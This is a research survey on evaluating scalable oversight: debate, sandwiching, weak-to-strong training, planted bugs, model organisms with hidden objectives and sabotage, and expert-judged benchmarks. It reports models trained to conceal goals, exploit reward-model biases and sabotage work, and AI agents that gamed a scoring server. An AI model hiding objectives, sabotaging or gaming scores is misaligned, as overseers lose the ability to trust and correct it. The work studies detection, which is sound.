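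In four of the five rows, debate leaves judges about ten points more accurate than consultancy does. But when no text was hidden from the judges, debate improved on their initial accuracy by much less. In the 2026 result, judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, but growing doubt alone could explain about half of that gain, because a judge who gave up a false belief and tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was higher when Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, rising from 46% before the debate to 65% after it.

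Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that how a debater presented a case could also sway human judges' verdicts, even when the underlying evidence stayed the same.

### Better models and a fuzzier task

As models have improved, it has become harder to show that people add anything. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested whether either of two aids would beat an open conversation with an already accurate model. One study showed people opposing arguments and another had the model guide their research, but neither aid gave an overall advantage. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) combined judgements from more than 420 people with an AI system's, using confidence to decide which to trust on each item. The combination scored only 0.4 points higher than the AI alone. The AI was wrong and the people right on 8.9%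 of the items, so even a perfect choice between them could not have added more than 8.9 points.

Both studies used questions with known answers, which current models often answer better than untrained people. To learn more from sandwiching, researchers probably need tasks that experts still do clearly better than the model, and many of those tasks are fuzzy.

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, came closer to such a task. Their model writes a requirements document, which describes to programmers what a new website should do. The user starts with a single vague request, such as to build a recipe-sharing platform. The system divides the project into small decisions and asks the user about each one, mostly by having them choose between options or rank them. Users can also say they don't care or don't know. Each answer changes which questions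 come next, and at the end the system turns the answers into the document.

To score the result, the researchers had a language model write a requirements document for each of several real websites, which served as the hidden target. They split each target into separate requirements, and an AI judge counted how many the new document met. The main test covered 37 websites and used a language model to play the user. The table compares the new method with an ordinary conversation and with coding tools that asked the user no questions.

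| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Small, structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

Zhou and colleagues advertise a 54% improvement, which is Gemini's relative gain over ordinary conversation, from 36% to 55%. Ordinary conversation was an unusually weak baseline, because Gemini did better when it asked no questions. The method scored 19 points higher than the coding tools with GPT-5 but only 2 points higher with Claude.

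Only one real non-expert took part in the interactive test, on ten websites. The documents got closer to the target as this person answered more questions, which is encouraging but is weak evidence of how other people would do.

Writing a good requirements document is a fuzzy task, but matching a hidden one is much more clearly defined. A new document gets no credit for a good idea that the target lacks. The simulated user also had access to the target and only had to recognise what it wanted. The experiment therefore shows that small questions can help users express what they want, but not whether such questions would help someone judge work they do not understand.

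Small questions may not be enough for that. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most methods for supervising stronger models split a hard task into parts and assume that a person can judge each part correctly. If the task is to find out whether a model is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing its own aims, one part might be deciding how far the results of an experiment on a different model apply to this one, and experts could disagree about that too. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

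### Objections and replies

One commenter on Cotra's post thought that projects that judge their success entirely by human feedback are doomed, because training would produce outputs that look good to people without being good. For the same reason, the commenter expected these projects to give the most impressive demonstrations. The commenter liked sandwiching because it addresses this problem directly, but saw an 80% chance that nobody could make it work across different domains without major conceptual progress.

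The commenter compared the problem to drafting a contract. A business owner knows what the contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but together they usually write a worse contract than an owner who is also a legal expert. People have had this problem for centuries without finding a good solution. Another participant replied that the owner could do as well as the expert after studying the relevant law for a year. This would be too expensive in ordinary business, but AI systems might be able to supply the equivalent of that extra thinking. Cotra agreed that outputs which merely look good are a major problem, but thought too few people had worked on sandwiching to know how hard it was, and that trying it might lead to the missing concepts.

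The experiments since then support part of each view. Experiments with dishonest consultants in 2023 showed that a capable expert can easily mislead a judge, and that debate reduced this problem. But the clearest successes have come on well-defined tasks with a text to quote, so the prediction about different domains has not been refuted.

The same commenter expected many readers to overlook what makes sandwiching hard, the requirement that no data from the experts enter training. Cotra agreed and regretted not stressing it more. Several experiments apply this requirement more loosely. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question, although their accuracy barely improved as they went along. Michael and colleagues also told judges the answer after every debate. Khan and colleagues were stricter, giving judges no feedback after the initial training. When they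 went from 30 judges to 21, they selected for agreement with other judges and good explanations instead of correct answers.

The website study shows how much the rule can matter. Zhou and colleagues trained two versions of the question-asking model. One learned only to avoid questions that the simulated user did not care about, and its score rose from 52.7% to 53.6%. The other was also rewarded for matching the hidden target and reached 55.9%. Most of the larger gain therefore came from a signal that real supervisors would not have.

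The experts' scores are no longer a held-out measure once researchers use them in the outer loop to choose between aids, even if no expert data enters training. A new group of experts, or a task the researchers have not used before, would give a more reliable check.

A model might also behave well only because it knows it is in training, and turn harmful once it is free to act. Cotra concedes that the proposed projects are not designed to reveal this, but hopes that milder versions will appear first, in models too weak to do serious harm, and that researchers who have practised supervising such models will be better prepared to study the behaviour.

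Another commenter objected to using sandwiching for moral questions. Suppose the supervisors mostly oppose abortion and the experts mostly support abortion rights. The two groups differ in their values, and neither has to be mistaken, but the experiment would count the supervisors as successful if they trained a model to give answers they reject.

The reply was that such disputes matter little for AI safety. The values that would prevent a catastrophe, such as not flooding a room to fill a cauldron, are mostly so obvious that nobody thinks of them as moral questions. On this view, an AI that did what one randomly chosen person wanted would probably avoid nearly all of the worst outcomes. This may be right about the risk, but moral disputes are still unsuitable for sandwiching, which assumes that the supervisors would agree with the experts if they knew what the experts know. That assumption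 is reasonable for a faulty translation or a dangerous drug combination, but not for abortion.

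## Experiments that hide or plant a known answer

In sandwiching, experts decide whether the supervisors succeeded. Researchers don't need experts if they already know the right answer and can keep it from the supervisor, as they did in some of the debate experiments by hiding a story. In *weak-to-strong training*, a small, error-prone model acts as the supervisor and labels the examples used to train a larger model. Researchers then score the larger model against correct answers withheld from its training. In other experiments, they plant a flaw, such as a bug in a program or a secret goal in a model, and see whether someone who doesn't know about it can find it.

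Both designs produce a clear score, but they use questions that people don't need help with, because the answers are already known. The results matter only if a method that does well on these questions also does well on tasks like giving health advice, where there is no answer key.

### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the design at OpenAI as a model of the day when people will have to supervise systems that know more than they do. They first trained a small model on correct answers, which made it a mediocre judge of the task. This weak supervisor then labelled new examples, making mistakes as it went, and a large model trained on those labels. Finally, the researchers trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, combines the three scores:

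PGR = (trained − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly. The large model reaches 70% after training on the supervisor's labels, and 80% after training on correct ones. The PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model only matched its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it does when trained on correct labels. The score is negative if the large model does worse than its supervisor.

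A student can outperform its teacher because it may already be able to do the task from earlier training on large amounts of text. The labels then only have to specify which task the researchers want. But the student could also learn to copy the teacher, including its mistakes, because the training rewards matching the teacher's labels.

On a fuzzy task, researchers have no practical way to measure the ceiling. Suppose people without medical training supervise a model that gives health advice. Doctors could get a fair estimate of the improvement by grading a few hundred answers from the supervisors and from the trained model. But to find the ceiling, researchers would have to train the model on thousands of answers they knew to be right, and if they had those, they would not need the weak supervisors. Without the ceiling, they might learn that the share of good answers rose from 60% to 70%,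 but not whether the model could have reached 80% (a PGR of 0.5) or 100% (a PGR of 0.25).

Researchers can use expert labels as the ground truth, but PGR then measures how well the student matches the experts, including where they are wrong. PGR is also unstable when the supervisor and the student are close in ability. A chance error of 1 point in the student's score changes PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.5 when the gap is 2 points.

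### Crisp benchmarks and chat preferences

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took millions of times more computing power to train than the smallest. On 22 language benchmarks with published answers, covering subjects such as common sense and sentiment, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were closer in size.

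The third task was to predict which of two chatbot responses a person preferred. It was the closest of the three to a fuzzy task, because no rule determines the right label, which depends on a person's opinion. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

Better training methods helped, though none worked on every task. One method rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers even when the supervisor disagreed. With the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Training a series of models of increasing size, each supervising the next, helped on chess but not on chat preferences. The best method for chat preferences was to first train the student on the conversations without showing it which responses people had preferred. This raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

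During training, students often improved at first and then got worse as they began to copy the supervisor's errors. The researchers also tried deliberately cheating by using the correct labels to stop training when the student was at its best. This raised PGR by about 0.05 on chat preferences and 0.15 on the language benchmarks. Combined with the training on conversations, it brought PGR on chat preferences to between 0.3 and 0.4. Someone working on a real fuzzy task could not do this, because they would have no correct labels.

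The tasks differed in more than how crisp or fuzzy they were, so the gap between them doesn't establish that weak supervision works on crisp tasks and fails on fuzzy ones. Burns and colleagues list the reason for the gap among their open questions.

### When AI agents searched for better methods

By 2026, chat preferences no longer looked so difficult. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published that April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

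The agents never saw the correct labels. They sent their predictions to a server that returned a PGR, and they could do this as often as they liked. The researchers concede that these unlimited submissions meant the test was no longer a held-out measure. The agents also tried to game the score in ways the researchers had not predicted. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic detected and disqualified those entries.

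A better test was whether the methods worked on data that had played no part in the search. The researchers applied two of them to judging solutions to maths and coding problems, changing the settings but not the methods themselves. The best one had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and its code score was still twice that of the human-tuned methods. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's ability to judge solutions without any training, which was much weaker for code than for maths.

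Wen and colleagues also tested one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production systems. The method, which had scored 0.78 on chat preferences, estimated how far to trust each of the supervisor's labels, partly by comparing them with the student's own predictions before training. On Sonnet 4 it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers found that the model's predictions before training were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. They suspect that a better way of prompting for those predictions would have helped, since they tried only one simple format. They did not run this test with the method that had scored 0.97, so it is unclear whether that method would have done better.

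### Whether PGR captures the hard part

Leike argued in *Alignment is not solved* that PGR has made progress measurable in several areas of alignment research, namely scalable oversight (helping people supervise models more capable than themselves), weak-to-strong training, and unsupervised elicitation (drawing out what a model knows without labels). One reader replied that this was a type error, because researchers can compute the number but it does not reflect the hard thing they are trying to study.

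Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their experiments might be too easy. One is that models may copy their supervisors' mistakes less often in the experiments than they will in real use. A model that has read a vast amount of human writing may be very good at predicting what people will say, including when they are wrong. With human supervisors, it could learn to say what they believe instead of what is true. The supervisors in the experiments are small language models, and models have had much less practice at predicting their mistakes.

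The experiments partly supported this worry. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students, although they had the capacity to copy more. When the researchers created supervisors with artificial errors, students did better if the errors were hard to imitate. A high PGR may therefore depend on the kind of mistakes that small models make, and human supervisors may make other kinds.

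The other concern is that the students had probably seen the tasks done well before, because their training text included people answering science questions and arguing about ethics. No such text exists for abilities beyond the human level, so these may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues did a small experiment on this, using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a newer model that had learned from pictures without category labels. The student still became much more accurate than AlexNet. This suggests that a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen labels before, although people can recognise the categories in this experiment at a glance.

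Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, but say it removes one major difference between earlier experiments and the real problem, because the supervisor is less capable than the model. They expect to remove other differences over time, for example by having eight-year-olds label data for the strongest models. Weak-to-strong experiments are also quick because they need no human participants, and a researcher can run them with any two models of different ability.

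Anthropic makes the more ambitious argument that if researchers find a weak-to-strong method that works across many subjects, they could use it to train models to judge fuzzy work, such as Claude's research plans. On this view, PGR's need for an answer key isn't a problem, because researchers need the key only while they are developing the method.

This argument depends on methods carrying over from one task to another, and the April 2026 results on this are mixed, even among tasks with answer keys. One method did harm when it was moved from maths to code, which the researchers noticed because they could score the code. If this happened with research plans, the model would produce confident judgements and nobody would have a score showing that they had got worse. There is little evidence on fuzzy tasks so far, and Leike's post itself reports little progress on the hard ones in 2025.

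Theory may eventually supply some of the missing assurance. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for a certain class of problems and under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount they disagree, which researchers can measure without an answer key. But a student that answered at random would also disagree with its teacher, so researchers would need to show that the assumptions hold for the task in question.

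### Planting errors in a model's answers

Weak-to-strong experiments need a whole data set of correct answers. Researchers can more easily establish a single fact about an output, such as that line 40 of a program contains a bug, by putting the bug there themselves.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code, by hiring contractors to add subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code, and made sure that an existing AI critic missed it at least some of the time. Other critiques of the program could then be scored by whether they mentioned the bug.

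The planted bug made people's judgements much more consistent. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned a particular bug. Their overall preferences were also more consistent when they had a description of the bug.

CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were experienced contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program, though some did not know the software they were reviewing. Raters preferred the models' critiques to those written by humans more than 80% of the time.

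To see whether this carried over to natural errors, the researchers collected programs in which ChatGPT had made a mistake that a human rater had already pointed out. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these programs 63% of the time. Part of the drop probably came from better human reviewing, since people found these bugs easier to spot than the planted ones. Part also came from CriticGPT itself. Without an added search step that favoured longer critiques, it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and it could be less thorough on natural errors than ordinary ChatGPT.

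Planting bugs was still worthwhile, because critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests on both planted and natural errors. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters disagreed so much about critiques of unaltered programs.

Somebody had already noticed each of the natural errors in this test, but a critic is most valuable for errors that everybody misses. The researchers therefore ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked as flawless, most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters checked answers marked flawless without seeing a critique, they gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

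This suggests that the critic can find errors that people overlook, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had singled out. The second raters had also just read an argument that the answer was bad, and CriticGPT invented bugs more often than human reviewers did. Nobody knew the true quality of these answers, so the experiment could not show whether the critiques helped raters notice real errors or persuaded them of errors that weren't there.

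Another experiment could separate them. McAleese and colleagues had ChatGPT attempt difficult programming contest problems many times each, until they had one solution that passed the contest's tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was which, without running the code. The errors were the model's own, and the tests determined which solution was correct. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly change the contractors' accuracy. The researchers think the critic was at a disadvantage, because finding a correct solution had taken many attempts and each critique was a single attempt. They expected more capable critics to do better.

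### Planting goals and habits in a model

Judging whether a whole model is aligned is harder than finding a bug, which is visible in the code. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that the ground truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown. Researchers therefore train *model organisms*, models with a planted flaw, much as biologists breed mice with a particular disease.

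Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained a model to please the reward models used in its training, even when it had information that users would not want the result. They first trained it on documents describing 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate where it does not belong. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases. The model also exploited the other five, along with new ones described to it in news articles, which was good evidence that it had acquired a general objective rather than 47 separate habits. Further training taught it not to disclose the objective.

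Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. To succeed, a team had to explain the objective and identify more than 90% of the biases. Three teams had the model's training data and its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and all three succeeded. On the fastest team, one researcher finished in 90 minutes. The fourth team could only send the model messages. It spent more than 70 researcher-hours, found fewer than 15% of the biases and never discovered the objective.

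The successful teams all won by finding the fictional documents, which made up one in every 10,000 items in part of the training data. A developer looking for a real hidden objective might have no such documents to find. Marks and colleagues warn that the documents may have made the game unrealistically easy, while training the model to hide its objective may have made it unrealistically hard.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could test their own tools on it. To run repeated tests on many models, researchers have used AI agents as investigators.

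In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs. The best of the added tools, which had another model write many openings for the questioned model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

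Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent knows to look for one, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an investigator would accuse a harmless model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included harmless models in a blind test of the audit Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two that had no such training.

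A human auditor working with an automated agent sorted all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own report and average scores exposed only the most blatant saboteur. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but that evidence was lost in a summary of about 2,100 conversations. The auditor found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

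| Test | Who investigated | Did training teach the model to hide the flaw? | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Teams with weights and training data | Yes | 3 of 3 teams |
| Marks and colleagues | Team that could only send messages | Yes | 0 of 1 team |
| Treutlein and colleagues | AI agent alone | No | 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Person with an AI agent | No | 3 of 3 saboteurs, no false alarms |
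| *AuditBench*, easiest group of models | AI agent, average over tools | Yes | 51% of runs |
| *AuditBench*, hardest group of models | AI agent, average over tools | Yes | 22% of runs |

### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

The two groups of AuditBench models in the table have the same 14 behaviours but different training. Models in the easiest group learned their behaviour from documents that described it. Those in the hardest group learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. The best tool succeeded in 87% of runs on the easiest group. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about 2 points, and most did worse.

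A result on planted flaws may therefore not carry over even to the same flaw planted in another way. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which training method best imitates the difficulty of auditing future models, and they recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways. They also suspect that all their models may be easier to audit than models whose flaws arose naturally. Training a model on one narrow topic changes a small part of its internal workings in a way that tools can detect, whereas a flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out.

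Planting can also leave clues that have nothing to do with the flaw. One team in the 2025 game got its first lead from a name, Carlos Mendoza, because the model that wrote the fictional documents kept reusing it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checks for such artefacts. In one, the model with the planted flaw and the original both solve school maths problems, and a classifier tries to tell their written reasoning apart. If the planting has left no trace there, the classifier will be right about 50% of the time. McAleese and colleagues had done a similar check by training models to detect whether someone had tampered with a program, and found that small models struggled.

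Sometimes it is unclear whether a model has the behaviour that was planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models against criteria the researchers fixed in advance. Each model had to show its supposed behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts that should trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed that of the ordinary model Qwen3-14B by at least 20 percentage points at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. Seven of the 13 models passed. If an investigator had failed to find the behaviour in one of the other six, the reason might have been a flaw in the model organism.

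The same researchers tested a new detection method on the seven models that passed, and it worked on all of them. Dropping the other six was reasonable, since a test needs a reliable answer. But the remaining models had the most pronounced behaviour, whereas a natural flaw might appear only rarely.

Researchers can make planted flaws more natural by planting a cause and letting the behaviour develop from it. The training data for one model organism in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* contains only conversations in which the user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it. Nothing in the data is false, but the model may learn to agree with whatever the user says, and the researchers test for this by giving it wrong answers. The drawback is that they no longer know in advance what they have planted. Marks and colleagues had the same difficulty with their hidden objective,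 because they could train particular behaviours but could not control what objective the model would learn from them. They had to run their own experiments to confirm what the model had learned before the teams could start looking for it.

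## Studies that use expert judgement as the measure

Researchers can test whether a model finds bugs by planting one in a program, but they have no similar way to create a known right answer to whether a project deserves four months of two people's time. To measure how well a model judges research proposals, they have to compare its judgements with those of experienced researchers. Because the experts' opinions stand in for the ground truth, it matters a lot how often the experts agree with one another.

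### How TASTE collected expert preferences

TASTE, a benchmark Baig and colleagues released in August 2026, tests whether a model can tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred. To build it, they started with 93 proposals pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write questions that might have prompted each proposal, and added some questions of their own. One question is what research would help when a model does well on benchmarks of known attacks but new attacks keep getting through after release.

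Opus then wrote 80 short proposals for each question. An AI grader cut these to 20, and an AI agent, with some human feedback, picked three. The agent favoured proposals that differed from each other and resembled the human-written ones, which the researchers thought raised quality but made the selection somewhat less novel. This left 135 proposals for 45 questions.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, a 3 meant an idea a research fellow might plausibly suggest, and a 5 meant one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence in each set of three proposals as weak, medium or strong. Nearly three quarters of the scores were 2 or 3, so many comparisons were close.

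Four researchers scored each set alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher with the two people in the other pair, because high agreement between partners might only have shown that one had persuaded the other.

The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair.

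| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All preferences | 53% | 49% |

The reported rise from 53% to 68% compares all preferences before discussion with only the strongly confident ones after it. Agreement across all preferences did not rise after discussion, and among strong preferences before discussion it was only 59%. Perhaps talking to a partner showed people which of their opinions they could defend, so their confidence was better founded afterwards. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57%, so pooling two opinions does not fully explain the rise. But the 68% is based on 65 preferences, so its margin of error is about 11 points and the advantage over 59% could be due to chance.

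Agreement was also higher when the scores differed more. For proposals that answered different questions, requiring a gap of two points instead of one raised agreement among strongly confident judgements from 64% to 79%. Baig and colleagues therefore kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. This gave 166 pairs, but a single proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. Six of the ten researchers supplied all the labels, and one of the six supplied 38.

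### Two estimates of human agreement

Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. In most of the 92 proposal pairs, the two proposals answer different questions, and often no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both. So they drew a score for each proposal from the other discussion pair and treated the proposal with the higher score as preferred. The two scores could come from different people. The estimate covers 85 proposal pairs because the other seven produced only ties.

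The more usual method uses only pairs for which another researcher scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues report that this gives 83%, but it covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

One reason for the difference is that researchers use the scale differently. Suppose a harsh researcher gives proposals A and B scores of 2 and 1, while a generous one gives them 4 and 3. Both prefer A. But if the estimate uses the harsh score for A and the generous score for B, it compares 2 with 3 and records a preference for B. Two researchers therefore probably agree slightly more often than 77% of the time. The two figures also cover different pairs, and the 50 pairs may be easier or harder to judge than the rest.

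Neither figure is the highest score a model could get. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that each researcher finds it with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement of 77% gives p ≈ 0.87, so a flawless judge would match the labels on about 87% of pairs. That is higher than the human figure, but the judge would still lose points wherever the label was wrong. The original 53% agreement, on unfiltered preferences, gives p ≈ 0.62. A flawless judge would have scored only about 62% on those preferences, and a test with 92 pairs could barely have distinguished it from random guessing.

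### What a score of 60% means

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best of the nineteen models tested, matching the labels on 60% of pairs. Measured from chance to human agreement, it covered

(60 − 50) / (77 − 50) ≈ 37%

of the distance. But with 92 pairs the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or about 5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The share of the distance could be anything from nothing to about three quarters. Even this is a little optimistic, because the calculation treats the pairs as independent and many of them share a proposal.

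Picking the best of nineteen models also inflates the figure. If nineteen people tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs, the luckiest would typically score about 60%. The models' scores average 52% and vary about as much as the coin-tossers' would, so the benchmark provides almost no evidence about which of the other models is better.

Other results give better reason to think that Fable 5 had learned something about research. Its score rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. It also scored 62% on the 52 pairs without the four most repeated proposals, where human agreement was only about 70%.

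When Fable 5 could see the questions, it scored 69% on pairs of ideas that answered different questions but only 31% on the 18 pairs that answered the same one. The models had the same instructions as the human researchers, to judge the ideas themselves and not how well they answered the question, but the models often judged the answer anyway. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these 18 pairs by an average of 17 points.

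The models' preferences also depended on different qualities of a proposal than the researchers' did. Baig and colleagues asked five models to rate which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. Each model's preferences closely followed its own importance ratings, which hardly predicted the researchers' choices. Its novelty ratings predicted those choices better, but had almost no influence on its own preferences. The models could apparently detect a quality that the researchers valued, but their preferences did not reflect how much the researchers valued it.

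### What the filter leaves out

To make the labels reliable, Baig and colleagues had to discard most of the judgements. After discussion, they had 353 preferences between proposals for the same question, but only 65 came with strong confidence, and only 19 of those also had a two-point gap. The benchmark mostly tests whether a model can tell a clearly better proposal from a clearly worse one, which is the least fuzzy part of judging research. A funder choosing ten projects from fifteen good applications has to make the close comparisons that the filter removed.

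Some of what it removed was noise. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements from the discussions by their main cause, and more than a third came from misreadings, confusing text, uncertainty about the question or ignorance of earlier work. But 23% arose because the researchers made different predictions, for example about how widely a technique would work, which an experiment might settle. Another 21% arose because they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of finishing the project, which is partly a disagreement about what a good proposal is. These two kinds of dispute are much of what makes the task fuzzy, and a model could do well on TASTE without helping with them.

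Baig and colleagues answer that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth on the hardest tasks, and that where people disagree, the ground truth is unclear. They therefore look for cases where people agree. The lack of a clear ground truth is a good reason not to score a model against one side of an unresolved dispute. But selecting for agreement also means that a high score on TASTE would not show that a model could be trusted with the proposals that divide experts.

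Some disputed pairs passed the filter because it selected for confidence and large gaps, not for agreement. In 16 of the 92 pairs, most comparisons with other researchers went against the label. Fable 5 matched the label on 56% of these and on 64% of the 63 pairs where most comparisons supported the label, but 16 pairs are too few to show whether the difference is real.

Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. The calculation that gave 87% assumed independent errors. If all ten researchers overrated a fashionable technique, they would agree more often and the labels would be less accurate. A model that also overrated the technique would then score higher than one that judged it correctly. The researchers came from two organisations in the same small field, and Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers' views may not represent those of other safety researchers. More discussion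 would not necessarily help, since people rarely argue about something they all believe. A better check would be to carry out some of the projects, including some the experts rejected, and see what they produced.

### Passing the tests and being merged

In software, researchers can compare expert judgement with an existing crisp proxy. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real problems from open-source projects, and automated tests check their code. In a real project, a fix would also have to satisfy the maintainers, who look after the code and decide which changes to merge.

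*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which code that passed the tests often fell short of the maintainers' standards. METR itself first reviewed one model's solutions to 18 tasks. It then recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change.

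METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would get 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points lower on average than the rates of passing the tests. About half of the models' changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

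Dividing by 0.68 is the Rogan-Gladen correction for a judge that rejects some good changes but never accepts a bad one. If the maintainers sometimes accepted a bad change, the models' true rates were lower than the corrected ones.

Many of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not check. Others failed to solve the problem or broke another part of the program, so the tests also missed plain errors. METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code, since each had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises.

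Whether the two measures rise at the same rate matters more for measuring progress. The test score rose about 10 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. The study is therefore weak evidence that the tests overstate how fast models improve, though it is strong evidence that they overstate how much usable code a model writes.

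Acceptance can also miss progress, because a yes-or-no decision doesn't show how close a rejected change came. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers would merge stayed almost the same. But with Opus 4, many changes that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on code quality.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI explains that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR found little sign of this in a small check, where only one of 27 problems had a solution that the tests rejected but maintainers would have accepted.

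### Writing the maintainers' standards down

Asking maintainers to review every new model's code would be slow and expensive. In FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, maintainers instead write down their requirements in advance. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. Lu and colleagues call a requirement a *blocker* if the maintainer would refuse a change that failed it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Other criteria, such as readability, add to the score only if the solution passes every blocker. Automated tests check some criteria and an AI judge checks others.

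One task is to add a function that prints all of the program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 regularly used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later redirected the function's output, only the first line would go to the new destination. The maintainer had classed this as a blocker.

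The people who write each task try to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, to find gaps in the criteria. They also write a good solution that differs from the original, to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode wrongly accepts solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, another test-based benchmark.

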